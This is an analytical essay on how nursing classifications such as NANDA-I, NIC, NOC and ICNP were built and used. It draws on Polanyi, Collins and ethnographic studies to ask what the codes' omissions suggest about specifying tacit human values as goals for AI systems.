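# What attempts to codify nursing care reveal about specifying tacit human values

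## What do nursing codes and AI goals have in common?

Nursing classifications are standard lists of defined patient problems, nursing acts and results that hospitals use to record and compare nursing care. Nurses have been writing such lists since the 1970s, and ethnographers and moral philosophers have disputed how much of good care a list can capture. People who build artificial intelligence face a task that looks similar, because they must tell a system, in a form it can use, what counts as doing well. Whether the two tasks are really alike is an open question, and the analogy needs testing against what happened on the wards before anyone draws advice from it.

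A man on a medical ward wakes at night, frightened, and pulls at the drip in his arm. A nurse comes and checks the bag, the flow rate and the skin around the needle. While she checks, she talks to him slowly, explains what the beeping means and rests a hand on his forearm. After a few minutes he lets go of the tube. His chart has spaces for the fluid, the rate and the time, and may also let her record that he was anxious and that she reassured him. It probably has no space for why she explained the beeping before she touched the drip, or for how she judged that he would welcome a hand on his arm when the woman in the next bed would have hated it.

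The man is invented, but the nurse's methods appear in nursing research. Of the 21 intensive-care nurses in *Intensive Care Unit Nurses’ Views on Recognizing and Caring for Inpatients’ Anxiety*, 14 stressed listening attentively and trying to understand what the patient feels, and participants also named calm speech, eye contact and gentle touch. *An integrative review of the use of the concept of reassurance* adds honesty, a genuine interest in the patient's worries and the nurse's physical appearance. Much of the scene is therefore fairly easy to put into words, but a new nurse who had memorised both papers might still not know what to do with this man.

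A specification states what someone wants in enough detail that a reader without the writer's background can act on it or check work against it. "Record the flow rate every hour" is a decent specification. "Settle the patient" works for an experienced nurse but not for a stranger, so whether a specification is adequate depends partly on who reads it. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people actually want, such as a patient's rating of his own anxiety from 0 to 10. A falling score usually goes with a calmer patient, but a sedative also lowers the score, and a patient may report a low number because he wants to be left alone.

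### Knowing more than one can tell

The usual explanation for what the chart leaves out is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The tacit dimension* (1967) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

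Polanyi's earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how this works. A person doing something skilled attends to a whole while relying on many parts, as a cyclist attends to the road while relying on small muscular corrections. Polanyi called awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the parts subsidiary. He argued that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a cyclist who concentrates on the corrections starts to wobble. Recognition works the same way. The nurse attends to the man's fear while relying on his breathing, grip and voice, and on other clues that she may never have noticed as clues.

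Polanyi wrote that textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but that the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. He took another example from the British police, who built likenesses of suspects from slides of 550 facial features. The composite picture could still serve only as one clue among others.

Lists still have some value, and Polanyi thought so too. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the elements of a skill and help in training, and that taking a performance apart deepens understanding if the learner then puts it back together. But he argued that written maxims help only people who can already judge how to apply them. And when teaching depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry out an instruction, the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do. The pupil fills in what the words leave out, and a specification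 is much harder to write for a reader who cannot do that.

The critical essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that people cannot tell everything at one time, or that they can never tell all of it. The difference matters to anyone drafting a code, because a committee with enough time and money can deal with the first problem but not the second.

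### Three reasons for not writing something down

The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls the mildest kind relational, meaning that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins met this kind in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had talked with someone who had a working laser. The electrical behaviour of one lead mattered, for example, but early builders kept that lead short because they were copying a design with a short one. Once somebody understood why the length mattered, they could explain it in a sentence. On a ward,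 the man's deafness in his left ear would be relational knowledge if the night staff all knew about it and nobody had thought to write it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as finding a vein by touch. Collins thinks such skill can in principle be written down, but that the description is often no use to a human. For example, Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which relates the curve the rider must steer to speed and angle of lean. No person can ride by following it, though a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to.

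Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. This is the kind that Collins says nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge would let us do so, though he allows that some genius may yet explain it. His example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread. Knowing how long a nurse may hold a stranger's arm seems to be the same kind of knowledge. The answer varies with the country, the hour and the patient, and it changes over time.

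Collins also says that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who meets them. So when a nurse says "I can't explain it, I just knew", researchers can't tell from this whether her knowledge can't be written down or whether nobody has yet asked her the right question. Her profession may also have reasons to prefer the first explanation. *Advancing the status of nursing* reports a general perception that professionals resist spelling out what they know because they want to keep it esoteric. A better test is to try to write the knowledge down, which is roughly what the makers of nursing classifications did.

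A list is only one way of writing, though. *Practical knowledge of experienced nurses in critical care* concludes that nurses' stories clearly capture knowledge about human relations that is hard to put in technical language. If that is right, stories can convey some of what a code omits and could not include, so showing that a code has left something out does not show that it can't be put into words.

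*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has classified tasks, not knowledge. It seems odd to say that a robot riding a bicycle makes a human cyclist's knowledge less tacit, or that the laser builders had knowledge of the lead when none of them knew that it mattered. The objection looks philosophically sound, but someone drawing up a code can mostly ignore it, since the practical question is whether anybody can write the item down. It matters more to a researcher who plans to get the content of a code by interviewing nurses, because nurses cannot report what they do not know.

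### Knowing how, and knowing what matters

So far this report has used "tacit" to describe both knowledge and values. *Uncovering Tacit Knowledge* notes that scholars have no agreed definition of tacit knowledge, and that one tradition, from management research, counts beliefs, ideas and values as part of it. When choosing goals, it is better to separate tacit knowledge, which is about how to reach an end, from tacit values, which are about which end matters in a given situation. A tacit value is a standard or priority that people act on and recognise in particular cases but cannot fully state in advance.

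*Perioperative nursing in public university hospitals*, an ethnography of operating theatres, describes a nurse who fetches and unpacks five large boxes of instruments, then puts her hand on the shoulder of a 72-year-old woman while helping to connect her to the respirator. The woman is already sedated, so she presumably needs little calming. The study classes the episode under viewing the patient as a human being, which seems a better reading than an attempt to calm her. The gesture takes hardly any skill, but the standard behind it is hard to state: the patient is owed this even when she may not notice, up to some point at which the instruments would have to come first.

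Evidence about whether nurses can explain a skill need not apply to whether they can explain their values. A study may find that nurses cannot explain how they spot a deteriorating patient, but any of them can say that spotting one matters. Conversely, a nurse may be able to describe every step of a breathing exercise but be unable to say in advance when a frightened patient's wish for the truth matters more than keeping him calm.

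Skills and priorities may also be hard to state for different reasons. A skill has an underlying process that an outsider might one day discover, as with the bicycle formula. A priority between honesty and comfort may not be settled until a nurse faces the case, and two good nurses may then settle it differently. If so, there is no hidden rule to extract. Collins's baker is a borderline case because "good enough" is a standard rather than a technique, so tacit knowledge and tacit values probably overlap most in what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. But he based his scheme largely on how scientists learn from one another, and it would be a leap to treat that as evidence about what nurses think patients are owed.

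### Two ways of giving an AI a goal

Reward specification means defining the score that training pushes an AI system to increase. The score may come from a program that checks the result, such as one that runs tests on computer code. It may also come from a second AI system that grades an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, each worth points. In both cases somebody has to decide beforehand what earns credit, and training does not reward the system for anything the score omits.

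Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or judgements. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) proposes this approach because people cannot anticipate every situation. In practice, researchers often show people two answers and record which one they prefer, so a proxy again stands in for their values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values and found that 79% never defined or described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a substitute. The 79% is approximate because the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper had defined values.

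The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s were a forerunner of reward specification and closely resemble the nursing lists. To build them, programmers interviewed human experts and tried to turn what they said into rules. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that these programs failed because they described a practice from outside and had no way to identify when breaking a rule was legitimate. A nurse who skips an hourly check because the patient has finally fallen asleep may be breaking a rule legitimately. Collins grants that systems trained on huge amounts of human text come much closer to how people absorb a culture, but he thinks they lack the early upbringing that moral understanding depends on.

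Researchers disagree about whether such systems can hold tacit knowledge at all. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the debate, including the philosopher Budding's argument that language models can acquire it in one technical sense of the term. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue more narrowly that experts form many of their judgements in conversation within small closed groups, and that a model trained on written text has no access to those conversations. Because the limit lies in the data, it would hold however capable the model was. It seems to apply to nursing as well, since nurses teach one another much of what they know by word of mouth, though recordings could presumably supply the missing data.

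### The question, and where the analogy may fail

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured roughly how much of people's judgements about texts resists being stated. They collected 317 million real judgements on 2.8 million items, including computer code, scientific papers and jokes, and set 42 tasks of predicting people's preferences. For each task they compared checks that a program can run, criteria stated in words for a language model to apply, and a model that learned directly from the texts and the verdicts. The "articulability gap" is their term for what direct learning predicts beyond the stated criteria. To make sure they had not overlooked criteria, they generated more by several methods and estimated how much a longer search would add.

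Stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law as whole fields, though they missed as much as 28% in individual coding tasks. In humour, fiction and peer review, the figure ranged from 61% to 85%. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out the rival explanations they could test, not to have measured tacit knowledge, and they have no data on care. However, they had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, and stated criteria accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference in one large collection of jokes. Since a field's reputation can be wrong in this way, people's view that good care is beyond words is weak evidence that it is.

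What nursing codes can teach someone choosing goals for an AI depends on whether the parts of good care they omit could have been written down. If most of them could have been, the lesson may be little more than to write longer and better lists and to ask nurses sooner. Omissions that nobody could have written down would favour having the AI learn from people, but only where people's conduct contains an answer to learn.

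The analogy could fail because a nurse who reads a code already knows nursing and fills in what the code leaves out, much as Polanyi's pupil does. A program that adds up a score does not do this, but a language model that grades against a rubric brings a good deal of background knowledge, so the comparison may hold for some AI systems and not for others. The purposes also differ, since nurses mostly use codes to record care they have already given, while a reward shapes what a system does next. That difference narrows once a hospital's income or a nurse's appraisal depends on what the chart contains.

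## How was nursing care turned into codes?

### Why nurses wanted codes

Until late in the twentieth century, many hospitals kept little trace of what their nurses had done. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, quotes a standard 1990 textbook on medical records, which says some hospitals removed the nurses' notes from an adult patient's file after discharge to make it less bulky. Staff stored the notes somewhere less accessible and destroyed them once the time limit for lawsuits had passed. According to the textbook, the notes were mainly a way for nurses and doctors to communicate, so they had served most of their purpose by the time the patient went home. Accountants often folded the cost of nursing into the price of the room, so the bills did not show whether a patient had needed a nurse all night or hardly at all.

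Nurses contributed to the gap. Joanne McCloskey, who later became one of the two main developers of the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), complained in 1981 that nurses wrote few care plans, even though hospital accreditation and Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, required them. Bowker and colleagues cite a 1917 remark that whenever a convention discussed record-keeping, some agitated nurse asked whether she was supposed to neglect her patients to write about them. Her concern was fair, and it still applies to codes because somebody has to enter them.

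Computers made the gap matter more. A nurse can write in the margin of a paper chart, but a database stores only what its designers have made room for. Bowker and colleagues argue that when hospitals join their information systems together, nobody can evaluate, account for or reward work that those systems leave out. The profession's best-known version of this argument comes from Norma Lang, a consultant on the international nursing classification, whom Gordon quotes in *Nursing Nomenclature and Classification System Development*: "If we cannot name it, we cannot control it, finance it, research it". Lang also listed teaching and public policy. Reporting requirements were another, more mundane pressure. According to Ozbolt (2008), community nursing agencies struggled to meet those of the US government's insurance programmes on paper, and from 1975 a series of grants paid visiting nurses in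 Omaha, Nebraska, to develop standard data items for home care.

Marjory Gordon, a nurse who studied how nurses reach a diagnosis, wanted codes for a scientific reason. In a 1973 speech, which INKA's *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) reprints, she said she had searched nursing and medical textbooks for a common definition of haemorrhagic shock and found none. If she reported on sensory deprivation in Boston and somebody else did so in San Francisco, the two might be describing different states of the patient, and nobody could compare the results. These motives conflict, because a researcher wants narrow, exact definitions, whereas a nurse who wants recognition for her work wants the list to be wide. The people who built the classifications tried to satisfy both.

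### From St. Louis to SNOMED CT

In 1973 Kristine Gebbie and Mary Ann Lavin, who taught at St. Louis University, called the first national conference on classifying nursing diagnoses. A nursing diagnosis is a judgement about how a person, family or community responds to a health problem or a life process. Pneumonia, for example, is a medical diagnosis, while "ineffective airway clearance" is a nursing one. Gordon reports that the 100 participants, who included ward nurses, teachers, researchers and administrators, worked from their memory of practice. They came up with about 100 terms covering 29 areas. They started from practice because nursing had several rival theories, and basing the list on one would have shut out the others. For the next 13 years the diagnoses were listed alphabetically, which Gordon thought wise in retrospect.

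The conference's task force became the North American Nursing Diagnosis Association (NANDA) in 1982. It changed its name to NANDA International in 2002 and to the International Nursing Knowledge Association (INKA) in May 2026, according to INKA's *Our Story*. The list of diagnoses is still called NANDA-I.

During the 1980s American nurses also worked on a minimum data set, a short set of facts about nursing that every care facility would collect. It needed standard terms for diagnoses, interventions and outcomes, but only diagnoses had a list that was at all advanced. The lists of interventions for any one condition were very long, partly because nurses learned that they should do everything possible and the profession had not set priorities among interventions. Bowker and colleagues report this finding from the conference on the data set, and it seems to me to matter more than the data set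 itself. The later classifications named the interventions but did not rank them, so a nurse on a short-staffed night cannot tell from the list which one to drop.

A team at the University of Iowa published NIC, the list of what nurses do, in 1992. A second Iowa team, led by Marion Johnson and Meridean Maas, published the Nursing Outcomes Classification (NOC) in 1997, which initially listed about 200 patient outcomes. Gordon notes that one of the Iowa directors had worked closely with NANDA, which may explain why all three lists have the same basic structure: a label, a definition, and a set of more concrete signs, activities or indicators.

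The International Council of Nurses, a federation based in Geneva, meanwhile began its own list, the International Classification for Nursing Practice (ICNP), which covers diagnoses, interventions and outcomes together. Gordon dates the start of the project to 1991, while Green and RimeBø (2024), in *Collaborating to support global digital nursing practice*, say the Council has supported ICNP since 1989. The Council may have decided on the project in 1989 and started work in 1991. The first trial version came out in 1996.

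ICNP has since moved into SNOMED CT, a general clinical terminology that doctors and other professions also use in electronic records. Under an agreement of August 2020, SNOMED International manages and distributes ICNP, while the International Council of Nurses keeps ownership and decides what it contains. SNOMED International's *New ICNP-SNOMED CT Nursing Practice Refset is first product from recent agreement* (2021) announced the first release in October 2021, a reference set (a marked selection of SNOMED CT's codes). The *ICNP SNOMED CT Nursing Practice Refset Release Notes* (2026) show that the January 2026 release is still based on the 2019 version of ICNP, plus additions the Council requested. Nurses had wanted their own language to make their work visible to others, but ICNP now reaches many of them as part of a language they share with other professions.

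### How something gets onto a list

The Iowa team built NIC from the bottom up, starting with descriptions of what nurses do in textbooks and other nursing literature. The team separated interventions from the smaller activities that make them up, and used focus groups and graduate students' ratings to help sort the material. It then surveyed individual nurses, specialist nursing organisations and experts on nursing theory. Nurses at field sites tried out the categories and proposed new ones. People also rated how similar the interventions were, and a computer program used these ratings to group interventions into classes and classes into broader domains.

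The Iowa procedure was more systematic than the one in St. Louis. Gordon attributes this largely to money, since the Iowa projects had large grants while NANDA began as a volunteer body. The procedure also favored care that somebody had already written about. Toni Tripp-Reimer, a member of the team, wanted an entry for culture brokerage, in which a nurse mediates between a patient's culture and the hospital's. According to Bowker and colleagues, she first had to get it into the research literature as something that nurses were already doing. A practice that nurses pass on only by word of mouth would be hard to add this way, even if it were easy to describe.

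NIC's editors still revise the list through suggestions from users, and they plan a new edition roughly every four to six years. The University of Iowa's nursing college gives the number of interventions in each edition in *NIC Books*:

| Edition | Year | Interventions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1992 | 336 | – |
| 2nd | 1996 | 433 | +97 |
| 3rd | 2000 | 486 | +53 |
| 4th | 2004 | 514 | +28 |
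| 5th | 2008 | 542 | +28 |
| 6th | 2013 | 554 | +12 |
| 7th | 2018 | 565 | +11 |
| 8th | 2024 | 614 | +49 |

The original 336 interventions fell into 26 classes and six domains, and the present 614 fall into 30 classes and seven domains, the newest being care for whole communities. (Gordon gives 34 classes at one point in her 1998 history but 26 at another, and Bowker and colleagues also have 26.)

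Up to 2018 the list's growth slowed as if it were nearing completion, but the 2024 edition added more than the previous two combined. I don't think this pattern is good evidence of whether the list is nearly complete, since growth could slow because the editors had caught nearly everything or because fewer people were sending suggestions. Bowker and colleagues point out a deeper problem with any claim that the list misses nothing vital. A critic needs records of something missing to show that the list has missed it, but once a hospital records care in NIC's terms, its records contain only what is already in NIC.

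Diagnoses go through a more formal process. Any nurse may propose one, a committee and outside experts review it, and the association's board decides. The current edition of *Nursing Diagnoses* (Herdman, Kamitsuru and Lopes, 2024) lists 277 diagnoses, 56 of them new according to its preface. The association's announcement, *The Quintessential Guide to Nursing Diagnoses* (2024), gives the number of new diagnoses as 54, with 98 revised and 46 retired.

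The association retired "unilateral neglect", a condition in which a patient stops noticing one side of the body or the space around it, because research had not identified causes or risk factors that nurses could act on by their own authority. It retired "decreased cardiac output" on the grounds that it was a medical diagnosis under another name. That settled part of a dispute Gordon had described 26 years earlier, although "risk for decreased cardiac output" remains on the list. Patients still have both problems, but whether a problem stays on the list depends on whether nurses can claim it as theirs to treat. A problem's absence from NANDA-I may therefore reflect a decision about professional boundaries rather than difficulty putting the problem into words.

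Gordon also describes a dispute over whether to diagnose people who are doing well. Supporters of the diagnosis "effective breastfeeding" wanted to recognise strengths and health promotion. Opponents asked whether it was an outcome rather than a diagnosis, and whether an insurer would pay to treat something that was already going well. The current edition has many diagnoses that begin "readiness for enhanced", including ones for hope, grieving and decision-making, so the supporters seem to have got much of what they wanted.

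### What an entry contains

Each NIC entry has a label, a code number, a definition, a list of activities and background readings. Labels range from Acid-Base Management to Anxiety Reduction. The University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview* defines an intervention as any treatment that a nurse carries out, based on clinical judgement and knowledge, to improve a patient's outcomes. The 1992 definition covered only direct care, which included treatments initiated by nurses or doctors and daily tasks that patients could not do for themselves. The present list also includes work away from the patient, such as Supply Chain Management.

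NIC standardizes interventions but not the activities within them. Bowker and colleagues explain that its designers left the activities open so that hospitals could keep their local ways of working and nurses could keep some discretion. A record might therefore show that a nurse carried out Anxiety Reduction without showing how she did it. For the frightened man with the drip, the record would leave out the hand on his arm and the explanation of the beeping, although somebody could have written both down.

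NOC entries add measurement. Gordon's example is Mobility Level, which a nurse judges through indicators such as joint movement, getting from bed to chair, and walking. The nurse scores the patient on a five-point scale, according to the bookseller ThriftBooks's description of the latest edition. The scale lets her record partial progress, whereas a diagnosis alone would show only whether the problem was present. That edition, *Nursing Outcomes Classification (NOC)* by Moorhead, Swanson and Johnson (2024), has 612 outcomes, 82 of them new.

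### Spiritual distress in three lists

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer tells her nurse that she has stopped praying and can't see what her life was for. NANDA-I long had a diagnosis for this, called spiritual distress. Open RN's *Basic Concepts*, a chapter in a free nursing textbook, quotes the definition: a state of suffering that comes from an impaired ability to find meaning and purpose through connections with oneself, other people, the world or a greater power.

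To diagnose spiritual distress, the nurse matches what she sees and hears to a list of defining characteristics. *An integrative review of defining characteristic of the nursing diagnosis "spiritual distress"* (Eshghi, Nikfarid and Zareiyan, 2023) identified 74 such signs in 21 articles from a decade of research. The most common included a lack of peace, a lack of hope and changes in anger or crying. NANDA-I's list contained 33 of the 74. The other 41 had already been described in the research, so their absence from the list is not evidence that spiritual distress is hard to describe. Nor is it clearly a fault, because a list of all 74 would be slower to use, and many of the signs, such as crying, are common in patients with other problems.

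The 2024 edition replaced the label with "impaired spiritual well-being", while ICNP still has "spiritual distress", which it treats as a profoundly disruptive experience. The newer term covers milder cases and may help a nurse act early, but it no longer names suffering, which is the first thing anyone would notice about this woman. NANDA-I files the diagnosis in a domain called "Life principles", where the classes for values and beliefs are both empty. They are empty because NANDA-I classifies patients' responses, mostly problems, and holding a value is not in itself a problem. The class for digestion is empty too, so the gap is not unique to values and beliefs.

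The nurse can respond with the NIC intervention Spiritual Support. The second edition (1996) defines it as helping the patient to feel balance and connection with a greater power, and lists 13 activities. Some are concrete enough for a stranger to check, such as encouraging the patient to attend chapel services if she wants to, providing the spiritual articles she prefers, or referring her to an adviser of her choice. Others are attitudes, such as being open to the patient's feelings about illness and death. One activity is to listen carefully and "develop a sense of timing" for prayer or ritual.

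That last item is a good example of how much tacit knowledge a code can capture. It records that timing matters, which a new nurse might not have realised, but does not explain what good timing is. Polanyi's remark that maxims help only those who can already judge how to apply them applies here. The entry does better with values. Chapel, prayer articles and advisers all depend on the patient's wishes, so anyone who reads it learns that the nurse is not there to promote religion. This is a moral standard, and the Iowa team managed to state it in a few words repeated down the page. The entry does not cover what to do when standards conflict, for instance if the woman asks the nurse to pray with her and the nurse does not believe.

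To record the result, the nurse would most naturally choose the NOC outcome Spiritual Health. She might score the woman at 2 on Monday and 3 on Friday. The episode then fits on three lines that a computer can count and compare with thousands of others, which was impossible when hospitals threw the notes away. But the three lines would be the same whether the nurse arranged a visit from a priest or sat in silence for half an hour. The scores also don't establish that either action caused the rise from 2 to 3, since a daughter may have flown in on Wednesday.

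### Putting a time and a cost on each act

Once the Iowa team had a list of acts, it could try to separate nursing from the room charge. *Estimated Time and Educational Requirements to Perform NIC Interventions* (Bulechek and Dochterman, 2003) describes how small groups from the research team rated all 486 interventions in the third edition, each group rating those in its own field. (Dochterman is the Joanne McCloskey of the 1981 complaint.) For each intervention, the raters chose one of five time bands for its average duration and the minimum level of training needed in most cases in most American states.

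The raters estimated that 20% of the interventions took under 15 minutes, 30% took 16 to 30 minutes, 17% took 31 to 45, 12% took 46 to 60, and 21% took more than an hour. They judged that more than 70% needed a registered nurse with basic training, 16% needed a registered nurse with further education or certification, and the remaining 14% were suitable for nursing assistants or practical nurses, who have less training.

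An earlier paper by the same team explains what the figures were for. Dochterman, Bulechek and colleagues (2001), in *Determining Cost of Nursing Interventions*, proposed to combine time and skill level into a cost for each intervention, then add overheads and set a corresponding charge. With invented numbers, an act that takes 20 minutes of a nurse who earns $45 an hour costs $15 in labour, and a hospital that adds $5 for overheads could put $20 on the bill or into a contract with an insurer. (The 2001 paper has 54% of interventions taking under half an hour, against 50% in the 2003 bands, a difference too small to affect the idea.)

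Nobody in this exercise timed nurses at work, so the times are estimates. Bulechek and Dochterman reply that other studies have found estimates by nurses who know the work to be accurate, which seems plausible for inserting a tube or changing a dressing. I am more doubtful about acts that nurses do at the same time as something else, because costing by the act works best for care that comes in separate pieces. The nurse calmed the man with the drip while she checked the flow rate. If a hospital charges for both acts at their full average times, it counts the same minutes twice. If it charges only for the check, it charges nothing for the calming, as was the case under the room rate.

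The training levels carried a risk that Bowker and colleagues had identified in NIC as a whole, which is that a list that makes nursing visible also lets managers see which parts they could hand to cheaper staff. Fourteen per cent of the 486 interventions is about 68, and the Iowa team published lists of them. Handing over this work may well be good for patients if it frees nurses for harder work. But someone could use the same document to argue for paying nurses more or for employing fewer of them.

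### The codes in 2026

Nurses never settled on a single standard terminology. The American Nurses Association recognises twelve, including NANDA-I, NIC and NOC. The University of Iowa's nursing college reports that hundreds of health care organisations have adopted NIC and lists translations of it into 13 languages.

However, INKA, which owns the diagnoses, reports a significant international decline in the use of NANDA-I, NIC and NOC together in *NANDA® 360, NNN, and the Evolution of Nursing Knowledge* (2026). Many organisations keep the diagnoses, with or without NIC, and write their own interventions or outcomes. INKA says the decline happened because each hospital has had to work out for itself which interventions and outcomes go with which diagnosis. Many lack the staff or software to do this well, so their care plans give every patient with a given diagnosis essentially the same interventions.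 Nurses complain that such plans take too little account of the individual patient.

INKA has an interest in this account because it plans to release a competitor to the two Iowa lists. According to its *NANDA-I Nursing Diagnoses*, INKA will publish NANDA 360 in 2027, a combined system with its own goals, outcomes and nursing actions. INKA gives no figures for the decline, just as Iowa doesn't report how its number of adopters, now in the hundreds, has changed over time. But INKA also admits a problem with the use of its own product, and its complaint about identical care plans is specific enough to take seriously.

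When hospitals use different lists or home-made terms, someone has to translate their data before comparing it, and researchers have begun to try language models for this. Macieira's *Nursing Knowledge in Action* describes a study, presented in 2026, of a system that looks for the standard terms matching the problems, goals and interventions nurses have recorded in local wording. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the standard terminologies and a language model then works from the results. The system was not accurate enough to replace expert reviewers, but it gave them a few likely terms to check, so they did not have to search a whole terminology by hand. A pilot at Case Western Reserve University, Project VISIBLE, is also using AI to identify NANDA-I and ICNP terms, according to the university's *ICNP R&D Centre* page.

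If this kind of mapping improves, it could partly answer the agitated nurse of 1917. A nurse could write a sentence in her own words and leave the coding to software and a reviewer, instead of searching through 614 labels. However, the software can only translate what she wrote, and Macieira makes the related point that no algorithm can learn from information that nobody recorded. A local phrase may also have no good equivalent in any of the lists. Much then depends on whether the reviewer is free to reject every suggestion and propose the phrase to the editors as a new entry. Gordon asked for something similar in 1973, when she urged the St. Louis conference to leave open categories in any computerised system.

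## What did observers see when the codes were built and used?

Geoffrey Bowker, Susan Leigh Star and Stefan Timmermans, who study how record systems shape organisations, observed the Iowa team's meetings while it was still building the Nursing Interventions Classification. They also read all the team's minutes and publications from 1987 onwards and held eighteen long interviews with the project's leaders, co-investigators and research associates. *Infrastructure and Organizational Transformation* (Bowker, Timmermans and Star, 1996) connected the classification with nurses' efforts to win recognition for their profession. Bowker and Star returned to the material in a 1999 book chapter, *What a Difference a Name Makes*. Minutes and interviews are good evidence of why the designers left something out, but much weaker evidence of what then happened to nurses or patients.

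### Three aims that conflict

The observers describe the team as pursuing comparability, visibility and control. An entry is comparable if it refers to the same work in every hospital, so that researchers can pool the records. Work is visible if it leaves a trace that managers, insurers and researchers can see. Control here means the nurse's freedom to judge what to do and what is worth charting. The study's main finding is that a classification of work cannot maximize all three at once, so its designers have to keep deciding how much of each to give up.

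Comparability conflicts with visibility because one list has to serve everybody. A geriatric hospital has no use for Newborn Care, and the team's studies suggested that nurses in a given specialty would routinely use between 20% and 80% of the terms. A hospital that dropped the irrelevant terms and added its own would describe its work more accurately, but nobody could compare it with other hospitals. The team decided that hospitals must adopt all the labels and definitions, and could make modest changes only to the activities listed under them. The publisher was responsible for enforcing this.

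Some of the hospitals that tested NIC wanted the team to standardize the activities as well, but the team kept them flexible. Standardized activities would have let a computer respond to a diagnosis by proposing an intervention with a single, well-defined set of steps. This would have made the records far more comparable, but it would have given nurses less control over their work, because such software works everywhere only if everybody works the same way. A nurse would have had to depart from the plan to calm one patient by talking to him and the next by leaving him alone.

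The conflict between visibility and control arose over payment. Nurses often stand in for physiotherapists at weekends, and team members complained that the payment sometimes went to the physiotherapy department or the hospital as a whole, if it was made at all. A record of who did the work would prevent that, but a manager can use the same record to watch nurses more closely. The observers cite research on French and Austrian hospitals, where computerised care plans gave nurses recognition but also exposed them to surveillance.

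Some of these conflicts are deeper than others. Comparability and control conflict almost by definition, since nurses cannot all follow the same steps and also choose their own. The conflict between visibility and control depends on who reads the record and what they may do with it, so a hospital could ease it by agreeing, for example, not to use care records in appraisals. The observers studied one team in one profession, which is not enough evidence to support their general claim about classifications of work.

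### The entry for Humor

The observers looked closely at an entry called Humor. NIC's second edition defines it as helping the patient to see, enjoy and share what is "funny, amusing, or ludicrous", which may serve to build a relationship, ease tension or anger, help the patient learn, or make painful feelings easier to bear. The entry lists fifteen activities. The nurse finds out what kinds of humour the patient likes, how he usually responds and when in the day he is most receptive, and she avoids subjects he is sensitive about. She may explain the advantages of laughter, provide games, cartoons and videos, choose material that causes "moderate arousal", point out something incongruous, encourage silliness, or suggest that he imagine a forbidding authority figure in underwear. She removes barriers to spontaneous humour, shows that she appreciates it and responds well to the patient's own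 jokes. She watches how he reacts and stops if the humour isn't working. Nurses are also told not to use humour with cognitively impaired patients.

A new nurse could learn from the entry that the patient's taste in humor matters more than hers, that timing matters, and that she should stop when a joke falls flat. She would still have to come up with the jokes herself. The warning about cognitive impairment is easy to follow but probably too broad. Plenty of people with mild dementia enjoy a joke, and an experienced nurse would know when to ignore the warning.

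Humor also has no obvious start or end. The observers could not see how anyone would place it on a timeline, as one could an injection, because a nurse should always be doing it alongside her other work. Average durations like those the Iowa team later estimated for each intervention therefore mean very little for Humor, and a charge based on them means even less.

The entry also treats humour as something a nurse does to a patient for a stated purpose, whereas people had traditionally thought of cheerfulness as part of her personality. A manager can therefore ask whether she used humour and whether it worked. A nurse who makes the effort can get credit for it, and a solemn one can learn. However, somebody has to decide whether sarcasm or a shared laugh over a dropped tray counts. NIC leaves that to the individual nurse, who also decides whether to chart the episode.

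The observers found the same grey area around technical entries such as managing swelling in the brain, so vagueness in NIC is not limited to emotional care. Some team members said the list was strongest, perhaps too strong, in the developers' own specialties, such as complex physiological care, and underdeveloped in community health and in social and psychological nursing. The thin coverage of emotional care may therefore partly reflect who was on the team. NIC later gained a domain for community care, which suggests that this work could be described.

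### Leeches, carts and evidence

The first edition, in 1992, left out leech therapy, although research showed that nurses in many parts of the world used it. Critics had not taken earlier nursing classifications seriously, and the team feared that an entry with folk and medieval associations would invite ridicule. The team added leeches to the second edition, once it felt it had established its credentials. Applying a leech is about as easy to describe as any nursing act, so the omission reflects only the team's concern about its reputation, not any difficulty in describing the care.

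Concern for the profession's image also explains why the team started with bedside care. One member told the observers that nurses think of nursing as laying hands on patients, and that the project would not have held their attention if it had begun elsewhere. But nurses also had to check the resuscitation cart on every shift, and a hospital that paid for nursing by NIC entries would have paid nothing for those checks. The team later added entries for such work. Its summary of the project, *Nursing interventions classification (NIC)*, gives Emergency Cart Checking and Supply Management as examples.

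Another member of the project told the observers that the team had rejected her intervention because no research supported it. She planned to publish a paper about it in a research journal, then resubmit the intervention and cite her own paper. Culture brokerage got onto the list in a similar way. Requiring evidence is reasonable, since otherwise any enthusiast could add a favourite technique, and a journal's reviewers might well have rejected her paper. But meeting this requirement depends partly on whether a nurse has the time, training and contacts to publish. Many ward nurses have none of these, so what they know is likely to reach the list late, if at all.

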